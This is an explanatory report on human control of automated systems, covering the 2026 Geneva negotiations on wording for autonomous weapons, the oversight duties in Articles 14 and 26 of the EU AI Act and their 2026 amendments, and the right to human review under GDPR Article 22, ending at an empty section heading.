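On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. Paragraph 36 called for "human judgment and control", without the earlier qualifier "context-appropriate", and made clear that this need not mean constant direct control. When the last session opened on 31 August, the chair offered a different version, and delegations spent much of the week on it. On 1 September a Korean peace group and a German foundation held a lunchtime event. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it under a title that includes the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

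The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a speech-recognition transcript of the main debate. The UN warns that such transcripts are not official records, and they contain mistakes, such as "controlling human judgment" for "control and human judgment". The proposals of Ireland, Norway and Israel below are as delegates read them aloud, so the written versions may differ slightly.

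| Version | Wording | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Judge, and control the effects, as far as the context requires |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "Human judgment and control" are needed, though not constant direct control | Judge and control, by direct or indirect means |
| Chair's suggestion | "Control and human judgment" are needed; people exercise control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" that the attack will be lawful | Decide, from the anticipated effects, that the use will comply |
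| Ireland's addition | People must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates | Judge, and be able to act on the judgment |
| Norway's amendment to Ireland's text | The capacity extends to reassessment when circumstances change | Judge again if necessary, and be able to act on the new judgment |
| Israel's version | Control may be direct or indirect, provided that the use complies with the law; measures "can include, where appropriate" a list | Comply with the law, by whatever means |
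| Adopted report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", with an account of how people exercise them and a shorter list of measures | Exercise both, with fewer specified safeguards |

### Why delegates argued over the order of the words

Unlike "human judgment and control", where "human" describes both nouns, "control and human judgment" applies it only to "judgment", so the control could in principle come from something other than a person.

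Israel had objected to "meaningful human control" in previous rounds. Its delegate argued that the phrase encouraged people to imagine continuous human control over a weapon after launch. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

The United Kingdom supported the inversion for a different reason. The British delegate described human mechanisms as only one part of the many arrangements armed forces use to control weapons. The judgment that applies the law, however, has to be human. The delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires judgments about an attack's expected effects and military advantage, and armed forces then carry out those judgments through "measures of control".

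This is a reasonable description of how armies work. A boundary programmed into a drone does restrict it, even while its crew are asleep. Pakistan answered that a person set the boundary, just as people set the time limit and the target profile. If the text attached "human" only to judgment, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Finland's delegate showed that this worry was plausible by remarking, in a different argument, that a weapon's onboard "self-control" could abort an attack.

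Pakistan also wanted judgment to come first, because people must work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Norway called the older phrase "already a major concession". It accepted indirect control, but wanted the text to show that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts and then be able to impose the result on the weapon.

Several governments, including Greece, Canada and Denmark, preferred the older word order but were prepared to give it up. Canada would do so only if the paragraph kept its second sentence, on the human role in deciding what control an attack needs. That sentence stated that humans exercise the control, which answers most of the grammatical objection, but it also contained the more serious problem.

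### Is a decision before launch enough?

The chair's sentence let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected that "provided" would let this determination replace control, because a commander could make it in good faith before launch and satisfy the whole paragraph, regardless of their ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway shared this concern and pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which it read as requiring people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

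The difference matters in the earlier example, where an enemy crew parks a mobile radar beside a school after the radar hunter's launch. Under the chair's version, the commander has arguably done enough by judging the area beforehand. Ireland's version requires that the commander be able to act on that judgment while the weapon is running, and Norway's amendment makes explicit that this includes making a new judgment, in this case about the school.

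Singapore replied that no armed force could carry out Ireland's proposal. When missiles are seconds away, a person has no time to intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system. A duty that lasts throughout the operation also seemed to Singapore to contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It would have accepted Ireland's sentence without the phrase "throughout the operation of the system".

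Norway denied that the sentence required constant control. It read the proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a judgment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that time. This answers much of Singapore's objection. The law does not require an air-defence crew to deliberate over each incoming missile, but it may well require them to switch the system off if they learn that an airliner will cross the area in an hour. Still, "throughout" is a strong word, and a government could not be sure that others would read it as Norway did. A drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link would be hard to reconcile with that word.

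The United States had suggested that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before use. Pakistan welcomed the idea but asked what "giving effect" involved. If it meant only that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander could meet the duty with a weapon that nobody can stop. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, the ability to act. The Pentagon's directive already requires "appropriate care" of the people who use these weapons, so a new text might have added something by also requiring that they have the capacity to act.

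Israel rejected even the chair's weaker requirement for a human determination. It argued that humanitarian law does not require one for each use, and that the paragraph should focus on the legal outcome rather than the decision-making process. Its version asked only that the use of the weapon comply with the law. States must already ensure this, so the sentence would have required nothing more of the people involved.

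### Requirements or a list of examples?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, took a position between the two camps. It agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. On this view, a commander can comply without a live video link, but only if the limits on the weapon are tight enough for the commander to know what it will do.

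For that reason the ICRC cared more about the measures than the word order. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged governments to keep all the detail in the July draft. In the debate, its delegate argued that every autonomous weapon needed all the measures, even if the specifics varied. The measures were already a minimum, and would become meaningless if governments made them optional. They set no maximum area or duration, and two required only that a user be able to do something, not actually do it.

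Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list, and introducing the examples of ways to limit a weapon's effects with words such as "for example". With either change, the list would remain true even if nobody took any of the listed measures. Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that the existing draft was already too permissive, with expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account".

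The chair's introduction to the list left unclear whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway praised this as clever. Pakistan would have preferred a mandatory list but could accept the wording as long as nobody made the list expressly optional. The ambiguity helped the negotiators, but it will be less helpful to a military lawyer who needs to know whether a weapon without an off switch is acceptable.

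Delegates also disagreed over individual items. The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements, reasoning that "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway argued that a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of engagements is more likely to stay within what its commander intended.

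A state can favour the word "control" while wanting weaker requirements, as China did. Its delegate called human control the core of the provision and supported the older word order. But China also wanted to remove the limits on scale, duration and area, and to require deactivation capabilities only "as needed". Russia likewise told a meeting the following week that human control was important for compliance with the law, and that each state should decide on its forms and methods, a position that lets a government support the word "control" without committing to much.

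### What the group adopted

On Thursday 3 September the chair presented a revised draft without the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" would have risked weakening existing obligations. The chair could find no verb that worked, so he deleted the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations.

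Delegates discussed the paragraphs on control that night in an informal session. On Friday evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight without officially ending late. The group's report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting finished in the early hours of the 5th.

The word order was unchanged when the chair summarised the result a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", together with a specification of how people exercise them and relevant measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked governments to link "human" to both nouns. Its later account, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations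 Growing* (2026), describes the report as affirming "human control and judgment", although the report places "human" only before "judgment".

The United States suggested the reference to law applicable in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch thinks it narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. That may be too pessimistic. During the debate, Norway thought the American phrase meant much the same as a reference to all international law, since it would include any human rights law that applies in war.

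Other losses are harder to dispute, since the final report contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blages this on pressure from certain states, including Russia and the United States. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham answered that the terms were already in use in AI and robotics, and offered definitions suited to autonomous weapons. Türkiye then objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. These terms concern what a commander can know about a weapon. Someone who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for a judgment, whether the text attaches "human" to "control" or to "judgment".

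The group also deleted a ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC had called this ban essential. In Hankyoreh 21's account, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require people to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria answered that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection. If the ban restated existing law, deleting it changes no one's obligations, but it removes the sentence that would have most directly connected the law to unpredictable software.

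The magazine lists several more deletions, including the limit on the number of engagements and the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission without a human's approval. The deletion of that rule is less certain, because Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a sub-paragraph on mission parameters hours before the adoption. The rule was either removed at the very end or survived in another form. References to design and development are also gone, whereas the central sentence of the Pentagon's directive is about design.

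The report does contain an agreed description of the weapons, which the group had long lacked. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description, under which a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the test is what the system can do, a drone whose crew approve every strike can still qualify if it is able to strike without them. Sari warns that the wording is broad enough to include parts of a sensor network that might feed information to such a weapon.

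The chair also stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one the attackers have identified, not a general category from which the machine chooses. The Pentagon made nearly the same distinction in 2023.

### Does the text create a new standard?

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. It understood "must" in the text to reflect obligations that each state already had. This matters especially for Türkiye because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty on which the British and Norwegian arguments relied.

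This correctly describes the report's legal force. France and Portugal, which were friendlier to the text, also reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty. The report only recommends that governments endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions.

The ICRC agreed that control over effects was not a new standard, but held that existing law already obliges people to anticipate and limit what their weapons do, so it saw the measures as spelling out a duty that armed forces already have. Israel, by contrast, treated judgment and control as possible means of complying with the law, not as rules in themselves. Everyone could accept that the phrase added nothing to the law because they disagreed about what the law already required.

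### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where governments had to decide what to do with it. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but decisions required consensus.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two plans that circulated in October. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a "draft protocol" by 2028. Both plans settled in advance that the agreement would be a protocol to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it.

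JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the conference from agreeing on a mandate for treaty negotiations. On 21 November, delegates instead told the expert group to elaborate an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons.

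The group's new task is somewhat more ambitious, since it must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the disagreements left over from the final week.

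One of those disagreements is over whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch. The group can reopen that question when it drafts the instrument, but it will again need consensus on the wording and on any recommendation that the instrument be binding.

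## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require, and of whom?

Unlike the Geneva text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is legally binding. As an EU regulation, it applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break it. It excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes, including the weapons debated in Geneva. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, covers high-risk AI systems. Some of these are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

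The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mostly covers what the provider delivers, and Article 26 covers what the deployer then does. Article 14 gives a good deal of detail about what an overseer must be able to do, but very little about whether the overseer has to do it.

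### What the provider must deliver

Paragraph 1, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Paragraph 1 does not specify who must comply, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible. Like the Pentagon's "designed to allow", this is a duty about design, but the word "effectively" makes it somewhat stronger, because a provider that supplies a dashboard nobody can understand has arguably broken the rule.

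Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a vendor that builds a tool to rank warehouse applicants should probably expect some customer to try it on managers.

Paragraph 3 allows the provider to use "either one or both" of two types of oversight measure. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. It can therefore leave much of the practical work to the deployer. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

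AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, illustrates this division in a non-binding guide with two invented cases, a smart insulin pump and a system that grants social aid. The provider supplies the interface and guidance on how to run the oversight, and the deployer adapts these to its own organisation. For the pump, doctors need to see in medical terms whether the doses are working, while technicians need the same information in technical terms.

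Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
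- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

### Which of the five abilities change anything

Only (d) and (e) give a person power over the system or its results. Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge and attention. Point (a) does refer to "addressing" anomalies, which suggests action, but the means of acting come from (d) and (e). AESIA takes much the same view, writing that (d) and (e) "absolutely determine the level of human oversight".

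The two powers work on different scales. Point (d) concerns a single output, such as one applicant's score or one insulin dose. Disregarding an output means leaving it out of the decision, and overriding it means replacing it with another result. Reversing it means undoing a result that has already taken effect, which may no longer be possible. An employer can easily reverse a rejection on the day the email goes out, but doing so is less useful once someone else has the job.

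Point (e) concerns the system as a whole. Its requirement for a safe state matters more than the stop button, because halting a machine can itself do harm. An insulin pump that stops delivering insulin may endanger the patient, so its designer has to decide what happens after someone presses the button.

Point (b) is the oddest of the five, since a provider has only limited influence over what a customer's employee remains aware of. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", which tests whether users notice deliberately wrong outputs. This at least gives the provider a way to measure awareness. But the article requires only awareness of automation bias, which users can have without resisting the bias.

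None of the five points mentions time, so an overseer could have every listed ability but only four seconds to use them. The better reading is probably that such oversight isn't "effective" within the meaning of paragraph 1, but the text gives no figure or test for how much time is enough.

The Commission's page also makes the rule sound firmer than it is. Its summary says humans "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system", but omits the qualifier that the law applies to all three abilities. The page does say that its summaries are not binding.

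### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares, say, faces on camera with a database to find out who people are. Unlocking a phone doesn't count, because that only confirms a claimed identity. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

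This is the only part of Article 14 that puts people in the loop. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until both checkers confirm it.

How much a second checker adds depends on whether the two people check "separately". Suppose each checker misses one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match one time in 25. If the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays close to one in five. Recital 73, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic logs could be a sufficient record of the separate checks.

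The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply in those areas where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The exception isn't automatic because it needs a basis in law, but a government that finds the second check inconvenient can propose such a law itself.

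### Is anyone obliged to intervene?

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". These requirements address several causes of ineffective oversight. For example, an employer is in breach if it assigns oversight to an untrained temp or to someone who may not contradict the software.

But a requirement to assign someone who can intervene does not require that person to do so. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle in Poland, says the Act is clear about its aims but less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI. The duties that come closest to requiring intervention are spread across several provisions.

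| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Must anyone change or stop something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) to (4) | Provider | Supply a system that people can oversee, override and stop | No |
| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Make sure two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Unconfirmed matches must go unused |
| Article 26(1) | Deployer | Take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use | Only if the instructions require it |
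| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign competent people with authority and support | No |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk | Yes, above a threshold |
| Article 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Yes |

The deployer's duty to follow the instructions could turn out to be the most important in daily use. The provider must describe the oversight measures in those instructions. If the instructions for a benefits system require an official to read each refusal before it goes out, a deployer that skips this step breaks the Act, but if they only recommend "regular checks", the deployer is obliged to do little. So a private company decides much of what the Act requires in practice, and it has a commercial reason to require little oversight, since customers buy such systems largely to save staff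 time. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the measures.

The duty to suspend use obliges a deployer to intervene when it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The deployer must then also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. One wrong output would rarely trigger this duty. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, describes it as suspending use "if risks or malfunction arise", which is broader than the legal test.

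These duties all fall on organisations, not on the overseer personally. Recital 73 refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A clerk who sees an obviously wrong refusal and lets it through may be breaking an employer's rules or some other law, but does not personally breach Article 14. There is a reasonable case for this, because a law that required intervention whenever an output looked doubtful would push nervous staff into overriding good results and would place the blame on the people with the least influence over how the system works. Below the threshold for suspension, the Act therefore ensures that the overseer can intervene, but leaves whether they do so to instructions, management and conscience.

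### From three models to five abilities

The EU began with a different approach. In April 2019, its High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines that named three models of oversight. A human in the loop could intervene in every decision cycle, though the group thought this was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop could intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. A human in command could oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social effects, and decide when and how to use it.

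The second definition is weaker than the usual one because, once the system is running, the person on the loop only monitors it. AESIA's guide uses nearly the same three definitions under other names, but avoids this weakness by letting that person intervene during the system's "life cycle".

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 replaced the models with four examples of possible forms of oversight, which it didn't rank. An official might have to approve any refusal of social security benefits before it took effect. A bank's system might refuse a credit card by itself, if a person could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button for the passenger, or its designers might make it stop by itself in poor visibility.

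The Commission proposed the first version of Article 14 in April 2021, which dropped the models and listed abilities instead. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament settled its own in June 2023. The final text draws on both positions.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022, and Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Effect on the duty |
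|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "Fully understand" its capacities and limitations | Council: "understand"; Parliament: "sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones | Looser, but achievable |
| Anomalies | Detect and address them "as soon as possible" | Council: no mention; Parliament: as in 2021 | Detect and address them | Looser |
| Qualifier on the list | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | Council: adds "proportionate" | "As appropriate and proportionate" | Looser |
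| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Parliament: halt in a safe state, unless interference would raise risks or harm performance | Halt in a safe state, with no such exception | Tighter |
| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Council: separately, with the exception for police and borders; Parliament: competence, training and authority | All of these | Tighter for some users, looser for others |
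| The overseer's competence and authority | In a recital only | Both: a duty on the user | A duty on the deployer in Article 26 | Tighter |

The change from "fully" to "properly" makes the duty more realistic, though it may look like a retreat. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, including the people who trained it, so nobody could have met the original duty and it would have given little guidance. "Properly" can mean as well as the job requires. For example, a recruiter should know if a model handles foreign qualifications badly, but need not know how it represents words.

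Removing "as soon as possible" weakened the list more. The phrase was vague, but it was the list's only reference to speed. Without it, a provider can more easily argue that a monthly report lets people detect and address faults.

The 2021 proposal already qualified the list of abilities, though critics of the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" sometimes treat it as a late addition that deprived the list of much of its force. Only proportionality is new, and it suggests that a provider may weigh the burden of a measure against its benefit. It is unclear how far this goes. On a narrow reading, it affects only how a provider secures each of the five abilities, so a factory robot would need a physical button but a ranking tool only a menu option. On a broader reading, a provider could omit an ability altogether. The narrow reading fits better with the requirement of effective oversight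 in paragraph 1, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

The 2021 proposal also required oversight measures to enable people to do the things listed in paragraph 4. The final text instead requires the provider to supply the system "in such a way" that people are enabled to do these things, which makes it clearer that the paragraph concerns the state of the product at delivery.

Dropping the three models allows one article to cover both an insulin pump and a benefits office, but it leaves applicants for benefits less sure of what oversight to expect. Under the White Paper's first example, they would have known that a person had to approve a refusal before it took effect. Under Article 14, a provider can choose that arrangement or a much lighter one for every use except biometric identification, where the article specifies the arrangement.

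### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. The Commission's consolidated text labels every amended passage, and Article 14 has no such label.

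Lawmakers changed when the two articles apply and to which systems. For the listed uses, including recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reasons they gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

The delay also exempts more systems, because the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the new regulation's preamble, once the first unit of a model is on the market, later units are covered by the exemption too. A vendor that sells one copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Its customers are exempt from Article 26 as well,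 because the exemption covers "operators", which include deployers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may shrink quickly, since few AI products stay unchanged for long, but it gives vendors a reason to describe their updates as minor.

Three other amendments affect oversight:

- The Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and may limit Articles 9 to 15 there. This could include Article 14, although the overall level of protection may not fall.
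- AI in machinery no longer comes under Article 14 directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The list of provisions that it has to carry over does not include Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers may have no counterpart for an AI-controlled machine in a factory.
- Providers and deployers once had to ensure their staff's AI literacy. They must now "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level.

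The last change matters more for overseers' colleagues, such as the manager who decides how many cases an overseer handles in a day, than for overseers themselves. This is because Article 26 still requires that overseers have the necessary competence and training.

### The unfinished standard and guidance

A harmonised standard is a technical document, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The standard for Article 14 could turn "effectively" and "proportionate" into tests that an engineer can run.

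No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement of that standard to 19 October.

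DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. In December 2025, AESIA still expected oversight to share a document with logging and transparency, but it now has its own part.

The table of contents DIN published suggests the drafters noticed what the law leaves out. It has headings for "reaction timeframe", for overload and conflict, and for testing for automation bias. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also has a heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which Article 14 doesn't mention.

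The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Much will depend on when the final version lets a provider rely on retrospective review alone, and on how it limits the risk that a provider may pass to deployers, which the draft covers under a separate heading.

Private standards bodies write these documents, with heavy involvement from industry. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request has some merit here, because the experts who define a sufficient reaction time will settle a question that the legislators left open.

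Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines would cover the obligations that follow. The 2026 regulation added Article 26 to the subjects this guidance must cover, but set no date for guidance on Article 14 or Article 26.

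### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a retail chain advertises ten jobs and receives 1,200 applications. Its software scores each CV, automatically rejects the 900 lowest-scoring applicants and passes the other 300 to a recruiter.

The applicant-scoring tool is almost certainly high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants does. Having a recruiter involved doesn't change the classification. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of compliance for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them differently.

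Article 14 applies if the vendor first sells the tool in spring 2028. If the vendor had sold the same model in November 2027, neither the vendor nor the chain would have these duties until the design changed significantly.

The vendor must build a tool that shows the recruiter what a score means and where it is unreliable, for instance with career breaks or foreign degrees. The recruiter must also be able to change a score, reinstate a rejected applicant and stop the tool. Stopping in a safe state would presumably mean that the software holds the remaining applications rather than rejecting them by default. To test for automation bias, the vendor could add a mode that gives a few strong CVs very low scores and records whether anyone objects. The vendor of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance before sale, so it is the first to decide what is "appropriate and proportionate".

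The vendor's instructions have to describe the oversight measures. They might require a person to read every rejection before it goes out, which would take 30 hours for 900 rejections at two minutes a CV. Or they might require a person to check one rejection in ten, which would take three hours. A vendor competing for customers will be tempted to choose the shorter check, and nothing in Article 14 clearly rules it out.

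The chain must put someone competent in charge of oversight, with training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature to reinstate an applicant lacks the authority, and a recruiter who has the authority but must fill all ten jobs by Friday arguably lacks the support. The chain must also follow the tool's instructions and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Whether a rejected applicant can demand that a person reconsider the application depends partly on another law, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

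The Act itself requires nothing in particular of the recruiter. Under the one-in-ten instruction, the chain must ensure that someone checks 90 of the 900 rejections, but nobody has to open the other 810. If the recruiter reads a sampled CV, thinks the score is wrong and moves on, Article 14 provides no remedy.

**When must the chain stop using the tool?** Suppose the sample shows that the tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and that most of these applicants are mothers. The chain then has reason to think that normal use of the tool threatens the fundamental right not to suffer discrimination. It must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty depends on someone noticing the pattern, so it would never arise if the chain's checkers just clicked through the sample.

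## When does a person have a right to human review of an automated decision?

In the EU, the right to human review of an automated decision comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts important decisions that software makes by itself. A rejected job applicant cannot use Article 14 of the AI Act to demand that a person review the decision. Britain has since rewritten Article 22, the European Commission has proposed to do the same, and California and Colorado have written their own rules on automated decisions.

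### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An online shop's choice of which shoes to show first would not normally qualify.

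Article 22 allows three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain "human intervention", express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention.

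Article 22 therefore does not cover a decision if a person took a real part before it was made. Human intervention afterwards is the remedy for a decision in which nobody took part. If a loan officer reads an application and refuses it, the applicant has no right under this article to a second opinion, even if the officer gave a lot of weight to a computer's score.

This makes some sense, since the applicant has already had a human decision. But it gives organisations a reason to add a person for the sake of appearance. Suppose a clerk confirms 400 automated refusals in a seven-hour day, at 63 seconds each. If those confirmations mean the refusals are no longer "solely" automated, the lender needs none of the three exceptions and doesn't have to offer any of the applicants a review.

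### What makes a human step count

In guidelines finished in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* describes the same reading of "solely", which is that no human participates meaningfully and actively. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, authority is a form of causal power and competence is a form of epistemic access. The guidelines set no minimum time, although 63 seconds would rarely be enough to consider all the relevant data.

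Guidelines don't bind courts, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in lawsuits that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted that argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

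BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers who sued, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that it did so in their case. The court looked at each driver's case separately, so a company cannot rely on a review procedure in its handbook to settle every case.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the Ola drivers wanted to know about the company's "fraud probability score", their "earning profiles" and how the company allocated journeys. Across the two companies, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides and calculating fraud scores. This matters because a low score can simply mean fewer good journeys, and the driver may never receive anything that looks like a decision.

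These were mainly disputes about information. The GDPR entitles people to learn about the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22, and the court did not let the companies use trade secrets as a general reason to refuse. Because the court found that the human review was symbolic, the drivers won an explanation but not a new decision. An explanation is still a necessary first step, because a driver who is told only that "our team has reviewed your account" can't tell whether anyone did.

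### When a credit score is itself the decision

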